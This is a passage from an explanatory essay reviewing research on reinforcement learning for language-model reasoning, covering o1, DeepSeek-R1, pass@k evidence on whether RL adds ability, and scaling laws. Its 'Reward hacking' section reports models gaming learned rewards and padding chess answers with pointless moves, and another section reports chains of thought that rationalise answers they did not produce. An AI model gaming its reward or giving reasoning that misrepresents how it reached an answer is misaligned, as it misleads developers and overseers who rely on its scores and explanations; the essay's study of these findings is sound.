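OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 as a model trained with large-scale RL to use its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL and more time to think. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. But OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and GPT-4o and o1 may differ in ways other than RL training.

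*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, provided a cleaner test. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The reward depended only on whether it followed this format and whether the answer was correct. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

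R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Using the most common answer from several attempts raised it further, to 86.7%. On the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek puts the cost of this RL training at about $202,000 in computing time, not counting pretraining.

During training, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and went back to try alternatives. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version squared both sides twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000.

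Longer chains have room for more words like "wait", so counting them does not show how much of the checking was useful. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt. Accuracy jumped at that point, and "wait" became frequent at about the same time. Still, R1-Zero came to use such words often without being rewarded for checking its work.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains mathematically how this can happen. In one example, an agent in a corridor walks away from the goal in the first of two "thought states" and towards it in the second. Changing its thought state earns no reward, yet after one round of improvement the agent learns to switch to the second state before walking. Hanna and Corrado prove that this kind of improvement selects a thought only if the agent already does better after having it.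 By this account, RL can teach a model to write "wait" if the model's next attempt is more likely to be right than its current one.

The starting model therefore matters a great deal. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained many examples of reasoning, including answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) argues that it does not. Either way, the experiment strongly supports premise 3 in mathematics, because a model that had only been pretrained became far more reliable through RL alone.

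R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, the released model, DeepSeek added worked examples in a more readable style, more RL, and a round of fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero, so the added stages mainly improved other things, such as following instructions.

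### Loss of variety

RL makes successful attempts more likely and everything else the model might have written less likely, including rare approaches that would have solved other problems. Zhou (2026) measured this in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics. The share of problems the model solved on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

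That drop is about as large as the differences between training runs, but pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts, though it had a fair chance of solving them within 256. Zhou's explanation is that a group of eight attempts rarely includes a correct solution to these problems. RL then has nothing to reinforce, while training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the rare solution even less likely.

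Zhou tested a remedy in which the base model first attempts each problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, training skips GRPO for that problem and instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and performance on rarely solved problems no longer fell. Zhou tested only one model, on mathematics, and the method can only preserve solutions the base model already finds. But preserving them also helps RL, because the model learns nothing from GRPO when all attempts at a problem get the same result.

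### Right answers from wrong steps

An attempt that gets both partial products of 47 × 36 wrong but still arrives at 1,692 earns the full reward. Correct answers with flawed working are common in harder subjects. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts check models' solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and 17% of the solutions had a correct final answer but a flawed derivation.

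Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a language model as the judge, giving a reward only if both the answer and the derivation passed. Compared with checking the answer alone, this raised scores by 8.3 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, 9.1 on the 2025 AIME and 7.3 on a harder test. AIME scores depend only on the final answer, so rewarding sound steps apparently led to more correct answers. This is good evidence that RL can achieve more with a better reward.

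The gain depends on how accurate the judge is. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts on 89% of solutions chosen because they were hard to check, while a program that only compared answers agreed on 66%. Models also tend to judge their own work poorly. *FABSVer* (2026) reports that, in several studies, models trained with RLVR often accepted their own wrong solutions. Such a model gains little from checking each step of a long task.

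### Reasoning that does not match the answer

A chain of thought can also become irrelevant to the answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu studied this in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026), using chess because a chess program can rate any move. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to name the best move immediately, and another to write out the best line of play, four to six moves long, followed by an estimate of how much it would gain. They then trained both copies with the same RL, in which the copies reasoned in words before answering.

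Both copies learned to play better. On a scale from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, the first copy's average rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and the second's from 0.60 to 0.75. But the first copy's reasoning got worse. Another language model rated how effective and efficient the reasoning was and how well it matched the chosen move. The first copy's average rating fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10, while the second's went from 4.9 to 5.1. In one example from the first copy, the chain of thought discusses moving the king to f2 and using the rooks, but the model then answers b2 to b3.

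Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first copy had learned to pick good moves without words and was rationalising them afterwards. This would fit Hanna and Corrado's theory, in which RL favors a thought only when it leads to something better. The judge's scores for how well the reasoning matched the move correlated only moderately with those of two human experts (0.68 and 0.43). Even so, the result is a reason for caution about premise 3, because RL can improve a model's answers without improving the step-by-step reasoning it writes.

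Training on lines of play is a promising remedy. It kept the reasoning intact but somewhat reduced move quality. A third copy of the model, trained on single moves and then on lines, avoided that reduction. After RL, its moves scored 0.83 and its reasoning 4.8.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means finding a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted. DeepSeek saw this when it used a learned model to reward helpful answers. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore relied on fixed rules to score reasoning, and limited the learned rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of RL.

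Models can exploit fixed rules too. In the chess study, some models learned to play pointless but usually legal moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook back and forth. When a model trained only on the task of proposing a move, these moves rose from 4% to 55% of its answers. Adding three other chess tasks reduced the share only to 48%. With a varied mix of chess data that emphasised naming the best move, the share was 14%, and it was 12% in a larger run of the same kind.

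The remedies can conflict. Wang and colleagues use a language model to detect wrong steps, but DeepSeek avoided such judges for reasoning because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes during long training. Better RL would need judges that catch more errors than an answer key does and are about as hard to exploit.

### Weak signal on long tasks

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes a 620-step task without error about 0.2% of the time. Zhou calculates that 98.4% of groups of eight attempts would then contain no success. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which would take eight times the compute, and about 88% of those would still contain no success.

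Long attempts also slow down training. Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says in the lecture *RL for LLMs* that o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, and that AI systems with additional software around the model now work for days or weeks. If the attempts in each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps took a day, and each step had to wait for the last, the training would take 28 years. Developers can run attempts for different steps at the same time, but the feedback would then be based on attempts by older versions of the model.

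DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering tasks because their tests take so long to run. R1 fixed 49% of the software faults in a standard benchmark, compared with 42% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base. On the AIME, where checking an answer takes almost no time, R1 scored 80% and V3 scored 39%.

Training on examples before RL starts is one way to make the first success less rare. The original Qwen2.5-7B proposed a legal chess move only 8% of the time, so about half of all groups of eight attempts would have contained no legal move. Fine-tuning on single best moves and other chess data raised the rate to 55%, which leaves about one group in 600 without a legal move, and RL then raised it to 98%. Dionisopoulos and colleagues did not try RL without the fine-tuning, so we don't know how much of the final result depended on it. Examples are also easier to get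 for chess than for projects that take weeks, because chess programs can produce endless examples of good play, and few people have recorded every step of such a project.

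## Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability

RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. It may have taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or the model may already have been able to solve most of them occasionally and RL made it succeed more often. The accuracy figures alone do not show which happened. In the second case, RL would have added reliability rather than new ability, and premise 3 would be true only in a weaker sense.

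### What repeated attempts can show

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts for 1% at k = 1 but 92% at k = 256.

Sharpening means that pass@1 rises but pass@k for large k does not. Expansion means that the trained model solves problems that the earlier model failed to solve in a stated, large number of attempts. Extreme sharpening can even make the trained model look worse at large k. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, and after RL it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 70%, while its pass@k for large k falls from nearly 100% to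 70%.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who gets one answer and can't check it, but the earlier model is better for someone who can run it 256 times and has a program to pick out the correct answer.

Researchers don't know p in practice, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n include a correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. This method averages out a lot of luck when k is much smaller than n. When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any attempt was correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky attempt decides the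 result. Most of the dispute about RL is about these noisy estimates, where k is close to n.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for sharpening, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions, most of which other groups had released. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to the AIME. The largest k was 128 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but those models had already had some fine-tuning before RL.

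With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that the RL-trained version solved. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model did not, but failed to solve four that the base model did.

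Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL-trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions about the same probability per token as its own more likely solutions. They conclude that RL makes the model more efficient at finding correct solutions, but that all the reasoning the trained model uses is already present in the base model. Two problems are very little evidence for a claim about all of the model's reasoning.

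Their comparison of RL algorithms showed a smaller effect than the crossing curves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. On held-out olympiad-level problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the trained models' ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. On an easier benchmark, all six trained models slightly beat the base model. The loss became clear only with longer training. After 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the olympiad-level problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%.

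They suggest a reason RL might be more limited here than in Go, where programs discovered strategies no human had taught them. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, so even random play sometimes wins. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, and random choices produce nonsense. Pretraining makes useful attempts likely enough for RL to work, but RL then trains mostly on the kinds of attempts that pretraining made likely.

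### Lucky guesses and saturated tests

A correct answer among a thousand attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who picked 1,024 numbers at random would hit the right one about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without any working, which left 18. They then read the solutions to those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these, five with at least one sound solution and one with an ambiguous result. The RL-trained model had solved six, four of them with a sound solution. Guessing also does not explain well why the base models caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

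Judging whether a solution is sound is harder than it seems. One problem in Yue and colleagues' paper asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items listed. The paper presents the base model's solution as a correct chain of thought. The model sets up a correct equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805, when the sum is 905. The method is right, so the solution could be counted as a success, but the model reaches the correct answer, 73, only because the two mistakes cancel.

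Popular benchmarks can also be too easy to show whether RL expands what a model can solve. With 1,024 attempts, many base models already solve nearly every problem in them. To avoid this, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a test of 181 problems selected from 53,682 high-school-level competition problems. Each was one that at least one of 21 small models had failed in all 1,024 attempts. They kept a problem only if o4-mini or GPT-5-Mini could reproduce the listed answer. They also fixed faults in the usual checking software, which can mark a model wrong for first writing 20 and then correcting it to 25.

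For each trained model, they counted how many of the problems its starting model had never solved it could now solve in 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Training | Problems the starting model never solved | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 5% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | RL | 115 | 8% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | Longer RL | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL with more exploration | 99 | 21% |
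| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

The Nemotron models come from *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that RL does expand a model's abilities if it continues long enough. This addressed an obvious objection to the work of Yue and colleagues, that their own training runs were too short. The longest had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. On MATH-Beyond, however, longer training increased the number of problems newly solved by the Nemotron model only from nine to eleven. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues think this may be because its training encouraged more varied attempts.

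Even these small gains may be partly luck. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts and a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 1,024. So if the starting models had tried again, they would probably have "expanded" a little too. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gains of the distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's solutions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concede that the distilled models' training also differed in other ways, but the results show that small models can learn to solve such problems. The RL runs seem to have lacked a way to find the solutions.

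### Gains that losses hide

A model's pass@256 can fall even if it learns to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted both gains and losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times, and tested it on three other benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem.

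The base model failed 265 of the 976 test problems in every attempt. After two passes through the training set, the model could solve 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it could solve only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Comparing totals would show only the net loss of 114 problems.

The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. If training had not changed the model, a problem solved only once in two rounds of 256 attempts would be equally likely to look like a gain or a loss. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rested on one correct attempt. Only three had five or more correct attempts, which would be unlikely by chance. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. So the experiment makes it likely that training expanded the set of problems the model could solve, but probably by far fewer than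 70.

Chen and colleagues blame overtraining. If one of eight attempts at a training problem succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but the model can already solve it, and the training changes weights that rare solutions to other problems depend on. The trade-off was especially poor late in training. On two of the benchmarks, going from five training passes to 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

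To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these, so they used a variant that makes each failed attempt less likely, which leaves more probability for other attempts. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined version that also gives some weight to problems with a few successes solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model. On the other three benchmarks, its pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's, so the method is better at preventing losses than at producing gains. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's, and each result comes from a single training run.

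### RL on a half-trained model

The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. Companies usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before applying RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and tried different kinds of training on each copy. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL alone raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%.

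Fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. RL on the same questions then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, so it only sharpened what the model could already do. When RL started directly from the half-trained model, both measures rose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model refines the solutions it has already seen, but has to find its own if it hasn't seen any.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics models that went straight from pretraining to RL. The studies also differ in k, the number of attempts per problem. In Yue and colleagues' curves, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so a comparison that stops at 32 may stop too early to show it. The Qwen2.5 models also had far more pretraining, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the mathematics versions had already been trained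 on a large public collection of competition problems. A model pretrained on many solutions may be in much the same position as a fine-tuned one.

Bansal and colleagues' result is less secure for very early copies of the model, because some training runs on these copies failed to improve and the figures omit those runs. RL also helped less on harder competition problems, unless the pretraining text contained more mathematics.

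### Shortcuts that nobody taught

It is hard to know whether a skill was absent from an ordinary language model before RL or merely rare, because nobody can search all its training data for every form of the skill. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that RL teaches models to combine skills they already have. But they started from a large pretrained model, which may have already learned such combinations from its training data.

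Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this doubt by controlling everything their model saw. They invented a grammar with 20 letters and a set of replacement rules. In one example, "ae" can shrink to "c" and "bc" to "a". They trained a small transformer on random chains of steps, where each step applied one rule forwards or backwards. The model then had to shrink long words to a given letter and write out every step. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules, so the model could have learned to use invalid steps.

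The difficulty came from a 256-token limit. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit at level 1 but not at higher levels, because each level adds a step. The researchers tested the pretrained model on 16 new problems per level.

| Level | Solved by the pretrained model in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 |

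The overall figure is 17.5%. After RL, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its RL training had only included problems up to level 3.

The model did so by inventing shortcuts. The rules shrink "bae" first to "bc" and then to "a", but the trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. It also learned to carry out two unrelated replacements at once. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step, and most of the shortcuts were valid. The order in which these skills appeared also looks like learning rather than just selecting existing solutions. In the first few thousand rounds of training, the model mainly got better at applying single rules. Combined steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds and overtook single ones at about 12,500. By the end of training, most combined steps reused shortcuts the model had discovered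 earlier.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same problems with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then stopped. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and both failures, rejection fine-tuning makes the step more likely because it copies everything in a successful attempt. GRPO makes the step less likely because it compares successes with failures, and the step appears in half of the successes but all of the failures.

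The results still depended heavily on the pretraining data. If the random chains rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. Adding more shrinking steps didn't help unless they were consecutive. RL built the shortcuts from sequences that the pretrained model already tended to write.

The researchers then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless symbols and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit but hardly any longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, and every solution used a valid shortcut.

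This is the clearest evidence that RL can expand what a model does, but the long problems required a shorter way of writing down steps the pretrained model could already do, rather than new insight. With a larger token limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them the slow way. Still, learning to take several steps at once is part of skill. Chess players and mathematicians do it, and people who can see that 47 × 36 is 47 × 40 minus 47 × 4 have more attention left for the rest of a problem.

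### How sharpened steps become a new solution

Considering single steps and whole solutions separately resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right half the time. The whole solution then succeeds with probability 0.5^40, or about once in a trillion attempts, which is too rare to observe in any experiment. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds about 13% of the time, and 16 attempts have an 89% chance of producing it at least once.

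This sharpens individual steps, since the model already made each correct step half the time, but it also expands the set of problems the model can solve within any number of attempts a researcher could practically run. Yue and colleagues' claim that RL strengthens what is already there is therefore compatible with Abdulsalam and colleagues' claim that it makes unsolvable problems solvable.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that RL has no successes to learn from on the problems that most require new reasoning. It proposes a curriculum, in which the training problems follow a planned order. This could work because RL may find successes on shorter problems made up of the same kinds of steps.

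| Accuracy per step | 3-step problem | 10-step problem | 40-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1 in 7,500 |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 13% |

When a model gets each step right 50% of the time, a group of eight attempts at a three-step problem contains a success about two times in three, so RL has successful attempts to reinforce. Once the model is 80% accurate per step, ten-step problems become useful for training, and training on those prepares it for the 40-step problem. Abdulsalam and colleagues' training mixture, with 60% of its problems at the easiest level, may have helped in the same way.

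A solution that depends on one unusual idea is much harder for RL to reach than one that depends on many ordinary steps, and this matters for difficult mathematics. If a model is 95% accurate on each of 39 steps but takes the one remaining step only once in a million attempts, it will almost never produce the whole solution, and practising the other steps won't help much.

### Where the trained model differs

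RL may not even have to change most steps. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the RL-trained version's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at only 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3%, and the mixture 18.4%.

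The trained model almost always began with "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the gain from RL, presumably because the word tends to introduce careful working in its pretraining text. One word cannot add new mathematical ability, but most of the gain came from later token choices. The mixture's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's, because each borrowed token changed what the base model wrote next.

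With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model only 61.4%. So gaining the accuracy that RL adds apparently does not require losing the variety it removes. However, the mixture has to run both models for every token, and Zhang and colleagues use it to find out where the gain comes from, not as a practical method.

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B during RL training, using 13 copies of the model saved at different points. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions that the model had got right, then trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether a solution contained an error. For one type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores showed no trend over the course of training for any of the three types of error. The activity at the final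 answer did change, and a classifier could use it to tell early copies from late ones with a score of 0.93.

They conclude that RL changes what the model outputs but not how it represents mistakes. The experiment is a narrow test of this. The earliest copy had already had 200 steps of RL, so the experiment misses any change before that. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the rest of training, which left little improvement to explain. RL could also change which step a model chooses next without changing how it represents a wrong sum, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such choices account for most of the gain.

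### What "new" should mean

Under the strictest definition, an ability is new only if the base model had no chance of showing it. RL can't strengthen an answer that never occurs, so it could never produce a new ability in this sense. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and even a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and base their argument on models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts before any RL training.

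A definition based on the number of attempts is more useful, but whether an ability counts as new then depends on how many attempts are allowed. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts would seem new to a researcher who stops at 1,024, but not to a company that can run a million. Any claim that RL does or does not add ability should therefore state the number of attempts. It should also state the model size, because the largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters and most had fewer than 10 billion. Nobody has published comparable experiments on the models behind the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

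Counting attempts is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. It is better to test whether the model can use the same method on problems that differ from its training problems. The circuit experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this. RL had required two kinds of shortcut, both of which remove a part of the circuit whose value is always the same. The trained model also correctly applied a third shortcut of this kind on seven of nine circuits, although nothing in its training had shown or required it. By this standard the model had learned something new, but it never used a shortcut with a different structure that would have worked on 11 circuits.

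Sharpening matters more for premise 3 than the debate suggests, because the premise is about carrying out long chains of reasoning reliably. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is not reliable, and its correct answer is useless unless someone can identify it. RL can thus supply what premise 1 demands even if every ability it produces could have been found in the base model with enough attempts. However, sharpening weakens the case for premise 4, because if the solutions are already in the base model, RL may be only one of several ways to bring them out.

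## Whether scaling alone could be enough

Even without RL, a much larger base model might reliably solve hard problems that a smaller one solves only occasionally. This would contradict premise 4, which is that neither more scale nor another method would give language models what RL gives them. But many people who believe in scaling don't disagree with premise 4, because they mean something else by "scaling".

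### Three meanings of scaling

Some people who say scaling alone could be enough mean scaling pretraining. On this view, a base model with enough parameters, text and computing power will reason well, and RL adds at most a small improvement. This is the only version of the claim that contradicts premise 4.

Others who say scaling is enough mean more computing power for everything, including RL and longer chains of thought. They accept that RL is part of the method and deny only that it needs new ideas. Amodei comes close to this view.

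Still others mean that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton drew this conclusion from seventy years of AI research in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". For example, the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that scale. RL is a form of learning, so his lesson counts against hand-written rules for reasoning but not against RL. It even gives some reason to doubt pretraining, which depends on human-written text.

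Writers can easily shift from one meaning of "scaling" to another. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, invents a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". When the Skeptic objects that the supply of text is running out, the Believer replies that RL becomes practical once a base model gets a long proof right 1% of the time, because training can raise that rate to 10% and then to 90%. The Believer's case for scaling therefore already included RL in December 2023, nine months before o1-preview.

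### The case for more pretraining

The results of pretraining are remarkably predictable. Researchers measure them by the loss, which is the average, over all tokens in a text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as models, training texts and computing power grow. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

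L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will say next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to 1.81. This would halve the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12.

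The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18%. The writer Gwern Branwen explained in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) why such small gains might matter. A model first lowers its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. After that, it can improve only by getting harder things right, such as what a character in a story knows or how a proof continues. With enough scale, the easiest remaining way to improve these predictions is to understand the text.

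The weakness of this argument is that few tokens depend on reasoning. Suppose that one token in a million is the result of a calculation like 47 × 36, and that a model learns to predict it with 100% probability instead of 10%. The average loss falls by only about 0.000002. Learning to multiply therefore lowers the pretraining loss much less than getting better at predicting common words does.

Even so, some abilities did appear as models grew. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 models of different sizes, all trained only to predict text. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions and less than 10% of two-digit multiplications right. The 175-billion-parameter model got almost all of the additions and 29% of the multiplications right.

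Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, because they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps often result from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady progress on digits can therefore look like a new ability. On either account, the progress came from size rather than RL.

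Chain-of-thought reasoning was one of these abilities. In 2022, Google researchers gave base models eight worked examples before each question. Writing out the steps helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. It raised the score of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57%.

Scaling pretraining much further would take more text than people have written. Patel's Skeptic estimates, by a very rough extrapolation, that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 arithmetic operations of training and about 100,000 times as much text as is available. AI systems now write original mathematics papers with far less training than that, since no company has anywhere near the computing power it would require. But their developers did not use pretraining alone, so these systems don't show that pretraining would have been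 enough.

### What a model can compute in one pass

A model that has to answer immediately also faces a mathematical limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a problem in one pass only if the problem splits into parts that it can work on at the same time. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping two of the cups. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture about such parallel computation is true, no such transformer can follow the ball in one pass through arbitrarily long series of swaps.

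A chain of thought removes the limit. The model writes down where the ball is after each swap, so each pass deals with only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that with a long enough chain, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, roughly a manageable amount of time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result in 2024. They also trained small transformers on problems of this type, and models with few layers did far better with a chain of thought than without one.

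The limit is less of an obstacle to scaling than it seems, because larger models usually have more layers and some step-by-step problems have shortcuts. Two swaps of the cups combine into one rearrangement, and two rearrangements combine into another. By combining pairs in each round, a model can reduce 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in about ten rounds. Circuits of a fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length, so multiplication is not one of the hard cases. However, there is no known shortcut for predicting the output of an arbitrary computer program.

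These proofs show that some problems require intermediate steps, but they don't involve RL, and PaLM could write such steps after pretraining alone. The proofs also show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### GPT-4.5 and its rivals

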